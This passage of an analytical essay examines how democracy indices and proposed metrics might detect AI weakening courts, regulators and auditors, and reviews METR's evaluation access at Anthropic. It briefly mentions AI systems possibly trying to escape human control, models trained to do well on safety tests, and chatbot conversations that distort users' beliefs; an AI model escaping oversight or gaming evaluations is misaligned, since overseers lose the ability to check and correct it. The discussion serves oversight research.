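Other democracy indices are not all independent of V-Dem. International IDEA (2026) lists V-Dem among the sources for its indices, so they may have the same gaps. It also lists a United Nations survey of e-government. A survey of that kind might raise a country's score for opening an online complaints channel, even if nobody has time to read the complaints.

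### When a check fails and nobody broke it

One could object that all these indices are designed to record what governments do, so they will miss decay that is nobody's fault. A hard case for them is a court whose judges nobody has pressured. Ministries now defend their decisions with the output of AI systems that the judges can't examine, so the court rules against the government in 10% of important cases instead of half.

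V-Dem's five indicators of judicial constraints measure whether the executive respects the constitution, whether it complies with the high court and with other courts, and whether the high court and other courts are independent. In this example the government obeys every ruling it loses, and no one has interfered with the judges. At least the four questions on compliance and independence, read literally, should get the same answers as before, so the objection holds for those items.

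The objection fails for V-Dem's question on executive oversight, and for the similar one about legislatures, because coders rate what happens in practice. If an auditor stops producing critical reports, the score should fall, whether the auditor is frightened, underfunded or unable to understand the software.

The reply may even work for courts, but only if the coder misreads the question. A court that defers to the government because it can't check the evidence issues the same rulings as a captured one, so a coder who judges by the rulings would probably lower its score for independence. But the question is about a court whose decisions reflect the government's wishes "regardless of its sincere view of the legal record". The judges here are sincere, so a more careful coder would leave the score unchanged.

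A more serious limit is that coders can rate a failure in practice only if they hear of it. Judges and opposing lawyers have caught many fabricated citations, which are easy to check because the cited case either exists or doesn't. The researcher Damien Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 court cases worldwide involving AI-generated errors by April 2026, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). But if a court accepts a false record from an agency's software and nobody finds out, the agency will seem to coders to have behaved well.

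Freedom House's event rule also makes gradual decay hard to score, because a slow loss of skill may never produce an event. V-Dem has no such rule, but its coders can easily repeat last year's answer. Eventually the indices would probably register decay that no one in particular caused, most likely after a scandal had revealed it, but by then the scores would add little to the news coverage.

Raters do have an event to score when a government responds to a flood of information requests, for example by charging a new fee. The fee is a public act with a date and a responsible minister, so Freedom House could lower the country's transparency score for it. Readers would correctly conclude that the government had restricted access, but they might not see that it was responding to the flood.

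### When AI helps the overseers

Some of the same changes make correction easier. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the complaints that looked machine-written came from people who had not appeared in it before, compared with 70% of the others. Many of these people might never have reached a court without AI. If filings rise by half and the same share succeed, successful cases also rise by half. A surge of complaints can therefore mean that people have become better at reporting harms while courts have become slower to act on them.

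Robodebt shows how useful this could be. Most victims didn't know they had a legal defence, and they could have used a chatbot to learn what the law required and draft an appeal. The department could also have used an AI model to sort through the tribunal decisions its appeals branch had no time to read and find that the tribunal kept rejecting the same calculation, but having the model would not have made the department want to know.

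Auditors and journalists already work this way. Brazil's federal audit court uses a program called Alice to read new tender notices every day and flag signs of irregularities. In 2024, reporters at *The New York Times* used AI to transcribe and search more than 400 hours of leaked recordings of meetings held by activists who disputed election results. Machine translation lets reporters follow another country's official gazette and lets immigrants complain to an office whose language they write badly.

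Governments also use AI to cope with the new volume. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, they introduced it in response to the surge, for example to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. George and Klaus report that California's state government has used AI models to help interpret what citizens write in its online consultations. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that any system that sorts submissions also determines who gets heard. That is a fair concern, but an overworked clerk who skims letters does the same, and the software may be easier to test for bias than the clerk.

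### Blaming AI for a fall

If a country's score for executive oversight drops in 2027, a reader can't tell from the number whether auditors lost their skills, their budget or their jobs. The score also combines gains and losses, so if AI helped the audit office and overwhelmed the ombudsman, the two effects could cancel out.

Even the detailed studies of courts can't isolate the effect of AI. Everybody got access to the same chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group of courts without AI to compare with. Shah and Levy call their results descriptive for this reason. Complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman rose by more than 50% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, attributes the rise to AI, a new law on renters' rights and greater awareness of rights in general, any of which could be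 the main cause. American state courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million in 2022, but a researcher at the National Center for State Courts said court administrators don't know whether AI is the reason (Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*).

Detecting AI in the text itself is of limited help. Researchers at Stanford ran a detector on one set of complaints from Santa Clara County in California, and it flagged between 10% and 98% of them as machine-written, depending on the settings. Stanford HAI reports that, after calibrating their method on filings with fabricated citations, the researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 18% of federal complaints in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises their reliance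 on it and cites a study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period, which is good evidence that false alarms are rare, but they have no similar evidence on how much AI text it missed.

Cohen-Sasson's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise AI could explain. Cases filed without a lawyer rose from 4,152 to 6,423 per quarter, so the additional 2,271 make up about 35% of the new total. The share of complaints that looked machine-written rose by 13.9 percentage points among those written without a court form. If that figure held for all cases without a lawyer, and none of these people would have sued without AI, AI would account for

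$$\frac{0.139\times6{,}423}{2{,}271}\approx39\%$$

of the increase. The true share could be lower, because some of them would have sued anyway. It could also be higher, because AI can persuade someone to sue, or explain how, without leaving any trace in the text.

Comparisons within the courts are more informative than the overall trend. Complaints on standard court forms leave less room for AI drafting, and the machine-written share of these rose by only 4.3 points. A similar comparison between agencies that accept free text and agencies that use short forms could show whether AI slows oversight, which national rule-of-law scores are too coarse to show.

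### What the digital surveys cover

The Digital Society Survey, part of V-Dem's dataset, comes closer to AI than the main indices do. V-Dem says it covers the political environment of the internet and social media, and Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues (2026) list its questions in *Digital Society Survey Codebook*. Coders rate, for example, how often governments and parties use social media to spread false information. If AI-made propaganda makes such campaigns more common, those ratings should fall, whether or not the questions mention AI.

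*Freedom on the Net*, Freedom House's yearly report on internet freedom, scores obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. In the 2025 edition the United States scored 73 out of 100, three points fewer than the year before, according to Freedom House's *United States*. It lost the most points on users' rights, scoring 25 out of 40. That category covers surveillance, so AI that helps a government monitor its critics could lower the score.

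None of the three headings is specifically about AI, and both surveys mainly cover what people can read, write and do online without interference. They may register AI as a tool of censorship, surveillance or propaganda, but they don't cover a judge who can't examine an agency's software or a regulator who relies on a company's tests. Adding "AI" to a few of their questions would make it easier to attribute a change to AI, but would still leave out these cases. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, an early pilot index, instead scores how vulnerable countries are before the damage happens.

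## Indicators designed for AI's effects on oversight

CORDA, the pilot index of countries' vulnerability to AI-amplified backsliding, is meant to avoid the delay in scores by rating the danger in advance. It covers 27 countries, and a higher score means less exposure. Denmark scores highest, at 86.2, and China lowest, at 28.6. Other researchers have proposed measures of how much influence people keep as AI spreads, and some have studied real conversations with chatbots. Hardly any of this work measures whether an oversight institution can no longer do its job.

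### What CORDA's scores depend on

CORDA averages scores for five drivers of backsliding: economic inequality, the information environment, splits within the elite, weak state capacity and polarization. About a quarter of its indicators (29 of 117) are about AI, and the rest are about the general health of a democracy.

CORDA includes the general indicators so that an authoritarian state scores worse than a democracy with the same AI capabilities, on the view that AI is more dangerous where power is already concentrated. That view may well be right, but including these indicators makes one of CORDA's main results much less informative. The ten highest-scoring countries are all liberal democracies, and the choice of indicators largely guarantees that result.

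New Zealand's rank depends heavily on how CORDA combines the drivers. It comes 10th with a plain average and 19th with a geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together. A geometric mean penalises uneven scores, and New Zealand does relatively badly on polarization. For example, take one country that scores 85 on four drivers and 45 on the fifth, and another that scores 76 on all five. Their plain averages are 77 and 76, but their geometric means are

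$$\left(85^4\times45\right)^{1/5}\approx74.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left(76^5\right)^{1/5}=76$$

so the second country moves ahead.

These numbers are invented, but a penalty of about two points is probably the right order of magnitude, because polarization scores vary less between countries than scores for any other driver. If the 27 countries were evenly spaced, they would be 2.2 points apart and New Zealand would lose one place. It loses nine, so many countries are probably bunched just below it. If so, ranks in the middle of the table don't mean much under either rule.

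The geometric mean is also a poor fit for CORDA's scale. CORDA rescales each indicator between the worst and best countries in the sample, so the bottom of the scale marks the worst of the 27 countries, not a complete absence of what the indicator measures. A geometric mean treats a score of 20 as half of 40, which makes sense only if zero means a complete absence. CORDA uses the plain average for its simplicity but describes the choice as still undecided.

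The pilot does not cover the government's use of AI inside the executive branch, which could remove the officials who might refuse an unlawful order. Its creators had defined the state capacity driver as the danger that AI outpaces regulators and that technology firms exploit the gap. They now want a broader definition, but find AI use inside the executive hard to turn into indicators because the effects depend heavily on how a government deploys a system. A count of purchases would treat two ministries with the same software alike, even if one let its officials reject the output and the other let the head of government configure it.

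### Policy on paper

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit, publishes the AI and Democratic Values Index, which compares countries' AI policies. Researchers can use public documents to answer many of its questions, such as whether a country has endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, or whether its law gives people a right to algorithmic transparency. These answers are easy to check, and they can change as soon as a law passes.

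The index can give countries credit for institutions that are weak in practice, the same drawback that made Polity miss Hungary's decline. A government could create an independent AI regulator with ten employees and no access to any company's systems, and the index would still count it. The index also covers whether countries put their principles into practice, but that is much harder to establish from documents.

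### Measuring human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their work and judgement, without any AI system seizing power. They would like to detect this early and propose metrics for each area:

- For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision.
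- For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content people create, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI become.
- For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect what governments do.

Only the last of these directly measures whether citizens still have influence. Most of the others measure how much AI a society uses. If AI drafts every judgment in two courts, the AI share of drafts is 100% in both, even if one judge rewrites half of the drafts and the other signs them all. The first judge may have gained time for difficult cases, while the second has handed over the decision. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing their influence among the open research questions, along with the thresholds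 beyond which the loss of influence becomes critical.

The complexity of legislation is a doubtful proxy too. Most people couldn't understand tax codes long before AI, and a chatbot that explains them could improve understanding even as the laws get longer. The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to gather metrics like this, but having more of them won't resolve how to interpret them.

*How to Detect and Measure the AI Dangers to Democracy* (Sandri and Novelli, 2026) proposes indicators for the information environment, elections and public administration. It draws on principal-agent theory, in which a principal hands a task to an agent whose work it can't fully observe, as voters do with politicians. The paper applies this theory to public bodies that delegate to AI systems and the companies behind them. Its criteria for a trustworthy agent come from a framework by NIST, the American standards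 agency.

Sandri and Novelli's central condition is institutional assessability, roughly that the institutions in charge can judge what the system does. This is closer to correction capacity than anything in CORDA, because a court can't find a decision wrong if it can't assess it. Their work is still a proposed framework, not a set of scores. They also stress that no current method settles how severe a harm is or how much risk is acceptable. If a system wrongly refuses 2% of benefit claims and decides the rest within a day, an indicator can report the 2%, but somebody has to decide whether that is tolerable. They worry that private vendors will make this decision without anyone noticing.

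### What chatbot conversations can show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed the largest dataset on disempowerment, 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude. It used an AI-based tool to look for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

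Moderate and severe cases became more common in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the people who send feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so customer satisfaction would be a poor warning sign.

The study measures potential harm to individuals, mostly in private matters such as relationships. It provides little evidence about oversight, partly because its definition of disempowerment leaves out what matters most for oversight, the loss of skill, unless that loss affects how accurately people see the world or how well they act on their values. An auditor who can no longer find errors without AI might never appear in such data. Someone who asks AI to draft a comment on a planning proposal, and gets one that misstates her views, does count as disempowered, even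 though she could still have written her own.

### The 8% assumption

Forecasts of how quickly institutions will lose capacity need a rate of decay. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, uses 8% a year. In the model, capacity $C$ is an institution's ability to contest and change an AI system's recommendations, and it develops as

$$C_{t+1}=C_t\,(1-0.08\,D_t-0.09\,U_t)$$

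where $D_t$ is the share of allocation decisions made without human deliberation. $U_t$ is 1 if the institution leaves its capacity unused that year and 0 if it doesn't.

The 8% therefore applies only if the institution delegates everything. If it delegates half of its decisions and stays in practice, it loses 4% a year and has 66% of its capacity left after ten years. If it delegates everything and stops practising, it loses 17% a year and has 16% left.

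Sahoo tests slower and faster rates and finds a point of no return after 8 to 50 years. Sahoo takes it as a sign of robustness that every scenario reaches such a point, but the equation makes the decline inevitable. It includes nothing that can raise capacity, such as hiring or training, so with continued delegation any positive rate eventually brings capacity close to zero.

The sources cited for the rates don't support them either:

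- One source is said to show that people who rely on AI get 10–15% worse at correcting it each month. The paper then uses 10–15% as a yearly rate. Compounded over twelve months, it would be 72–86%.
- For the loss of complex skills over months, the paper cites an article titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory".
- It cites a 1989 book for the yearly loss of skill after Britain privatised prisons. Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.
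- A paper by Leggett appears as a study of organisational succession, although Kulveit and colleagues describe it as an argument about corporate capitalism.

The paper's test against American budget data has a similar problem. It gives 2007 spending on prevention as $150 billion, or about 86% of total federal spending, but total federal spending that year was around $2.7 trillion. The 86% is probably prevention's share of prevention and emergency spending combined.

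Skills may still decay, and 8% could be too low. Sahoo acknowledges that the estimates are very uncertain and would prefer to fit them to 30 years of data from many institutions. Until someone collects such data, 8% is only an assumption to try in calculations.

The paper also suggests observable proxies, such as how often people challenge an AI system's recommendations. It treats a falling rate as a sign of lost capacity, but the rate would also fall if the recommendations improved. Another proxy compares how long people and AI take to reach a decision. That gap widens whenever computers get faster, even if people are as capable as before.

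### A panel of measures for one regulator

A few measurements at a single agency could track actual loss of oversight more closely than any of these indices. In a hypothetical example, a regulator's 60 caseworkers decide 1,000 complaints against lenders each month in 2026. The regulator then adopts an AI system that drafts every decision, and by 2028 the agency decides 1,500 complaints a month.

| Measure | 2026 | 2028 | How it could mislead | How the agency could game it |
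|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions an official could overturn | 100% | 40% | Officials may have the power and never use it | Add an override button but allow no time to use it |
| Appeals that succeed | 20% | 8% | Falls if decisions improve, but also if appeal judges start to defer | Settle the strongest appeals before a ruling |
| Average time from complaint to remedy | 4 months | 2 months | Leaves out people who never get a remedy | Restart the clock when a complainant sends a new document |
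| Backlog | 3,000 | 1,500 | Falls if people give up complaining | Reclassify complaints as enquiries |
| Caseworkers who can check a decision without AI | 45 of 60 | 15 of 60 | A few specialists may be enough | Coach staff for the test |
| Auditors' data requests met in full | 95% | 60% | Rises if auditors stop asking for what they expect to be refused | Deliver files in an unusable format |

A minister who looked only at the third and fourth rows would see an improvement, but the two rows measure nearly the same thing. If the regulator decides 1,000 complaints a month and 3,000 are waiting, a new complaint waits about three months for a decision, and the lender takes another month to pay. In 2028 the wait for a decision is one month, and payment takes another month.

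The average time to remedy can fall because the regulator helps fewer people. Someone who wins only on appeal may wait more than a year, so if fewer appeals succeed, fewer long waits enter the average. The regulator should also report how long its open cases, including appeals, have been pending.

The fall in successful appeals is the hardest number to interpret. To find out what it means, outside reviewers could decide 400 randomly chosen cases from each year again, without AI. Say they find that 5% of the original decisions were wrong in both years. In 2026 people appealed 10% of the 12,000 decisions and won 20% of those appeals, which corrected 240 errors. In 2028 they appealed 4% of the 18,000 decisions and won 8%, which corrected about 58. The share of errors that appeals corrected was

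$$\frac{240}{0.05\times12{,}000}=40\%\ \text{in 2026},\qquad\frac{58}{0.05\times18{,}000}\approx6\%\ \text{in 2028}$$

The decisions were no better or worse than before, but people had almost stopped getting the bad ones fixed. With 400 cases, the error rate is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, so the true share of bad decisions that were fixed could be from 28% to 69% in 2026 and from 5% to 11% in 2028. Even so, the two ranges don't overlap. The calculation assumes that every successful appeal corrected a real mistake, which the reviewers could check with a second sample.

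This share is probably the best indicator in the panel, because it comes close to measuring correction directly. But it has to come from outside the agency, and it depends on reviewers who can still do the work without AI.

The first row needs a strict definition. An official can overturn a decision only if she has the authority, the file and enough time to read it. Even then she may approve whatever the system drafts. An independent tester could put deliberately wrong drafts into the normal workload, count how many officials approve, and stop those before they reach a complainant. The test of unaided checking works much like the study of Polish doctors who performed colonoscopies without AI. Testers switch the system off and give caseworkers old cases with known answers. They should choose the caseworkers at random so managers can't send only the best.

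### Recording how much an evaluator can see

The last row of the table, auditors' access to data, matters for AI companies as well as public agencies, because regulators may have to rely on what developers show to them or to outside evaluators. Recent work at the AI company Anthropic by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, shows what a record of access could contain.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. It saw internal training data and benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

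Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

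A simple count of redactions would rank this assessment as less open than a review of Anthropic that METR had published about two weeks earlier. In that one, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported no redactions at all. But they had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The November assessment rested on far more evidence, and therefore contained far more that the company wanted to hide. A useful record would keep two things apart:

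- What the evaluator saw, including the requests it made and the ones the company refused.
- What the public saw, including how much of the evidence behind the main conclusions the company removed and whether it could block publication.

Even a list of refusals can mislead. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR never asked to use the unreleased models itself, so the list wouldn't show that METR hadn't used them. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may also avoid awkward requests.

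The access produced information that outsiders lacked. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, so the detection lag was almost four months. Most annual democracy indices are slower, but four months is a long time in AI development.

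Earlier reviews would give the record a starting point. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied heavily on internal evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. It should also be possible to compare companies, since METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

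It is less clear how much an evaluator's access is worth when the public can't see the evidence. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything because some details would help malicious actors or competitors. It has begun to give a METR team access similar to its employees', and says evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that this is enough. Unlike financial auditors, who apply settled rules, AI evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence and debate it. Cotra's argument seems right for METR's assessment, in which even Anthropic's staff disagreed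 about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

Companies also grant all of this access voluntarily and can withdraw it, whereas a court or legislature can compel disclosure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Congress should want to see the unredacted report and backs a proposal to subpoena the company. A record of access should therefore state whether the evaluator had a legal right to the data or only the company's permission.

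### Tests the panel would have to pass

Such a panel needs to be tested on past failures before anyone relies on it. CORDA's sensitivity analysis is useful for showing how the ranking changes under different weights, but it can't show whether a low score precedes damage. Few cases of AI weakening oversight have been documented, so a first trial would have to use older failures involving simpler software.

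The panel has to break appeals down by the rule that the agency applied, because the overall success rate can hide a faulty rule. In the Robodebt case, the tribunal kept rejecting income averaging from 2016 onwards. If 300 of its 13,000 decisions a year concerned averaging and all of those appeals succeeded, while 25% of the others did, the overall success rate would have been about 27%, which would not have stood out.

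The other, more serious flaw is that none of the six measures shows that the department kept using the method after losing these cases. The panel needs a seventh measure, the share of rulings against an agency that the agency applies to similar cases within, say, six months.

Britain's Post Office scandal would be a good second trial. Courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local branches, based on data from faulty accounting software called Horizon, and the defendants struggled to get records of the software's known errors. The measure of data access should have been low for years, if it covered defendants' requests as well as auditors'. The panel's designers should choose the measures and set the alarm thresholds before looking at this case, to limit hindsight bias.

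False alarms will be common if many agencies adopt the panel, as they would be with V-Dem's individual indicators. Fifty regulators reporting seven measures each quarter would produce 1,400 readings a year. If noise triggers an alarm in 1% of them, that makes 14 false alarms a year. Requiring two measures to worsen together would help here too, but backlog and waiting time shouldn't count as two separate measures, because they almost always move together. A new law or a recession can also double the number of complaints without a loss of capacity, so a comparison with similar agencies that don't use AI would be more useful than a fixed threshold.

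The data should come from sources with no stake in the result. Appeal courts can supply their own rulings, auditors can log their own requests, and complainants can report in a survey when they received their money. A regulator checking whether it depends too much on its software vendor should not have to rely on figures from that vendor's dashboard.

The questions also have to stay the same while the technology changes, which may be the hardest requirement. In 2026 a "decision" might mean one letter that an official signs. By 2028 an AI agent might split the same decision into thirty steps, of which an official approves one, and the agency could report either 100% or 3% human approval. Counting outcomes for complainants instead of steps avoids this problem. When a definition has to change, the agency should report results under both the old and new versions for at least a year, so that readers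 can tell whether oversight changed or only the definition did.
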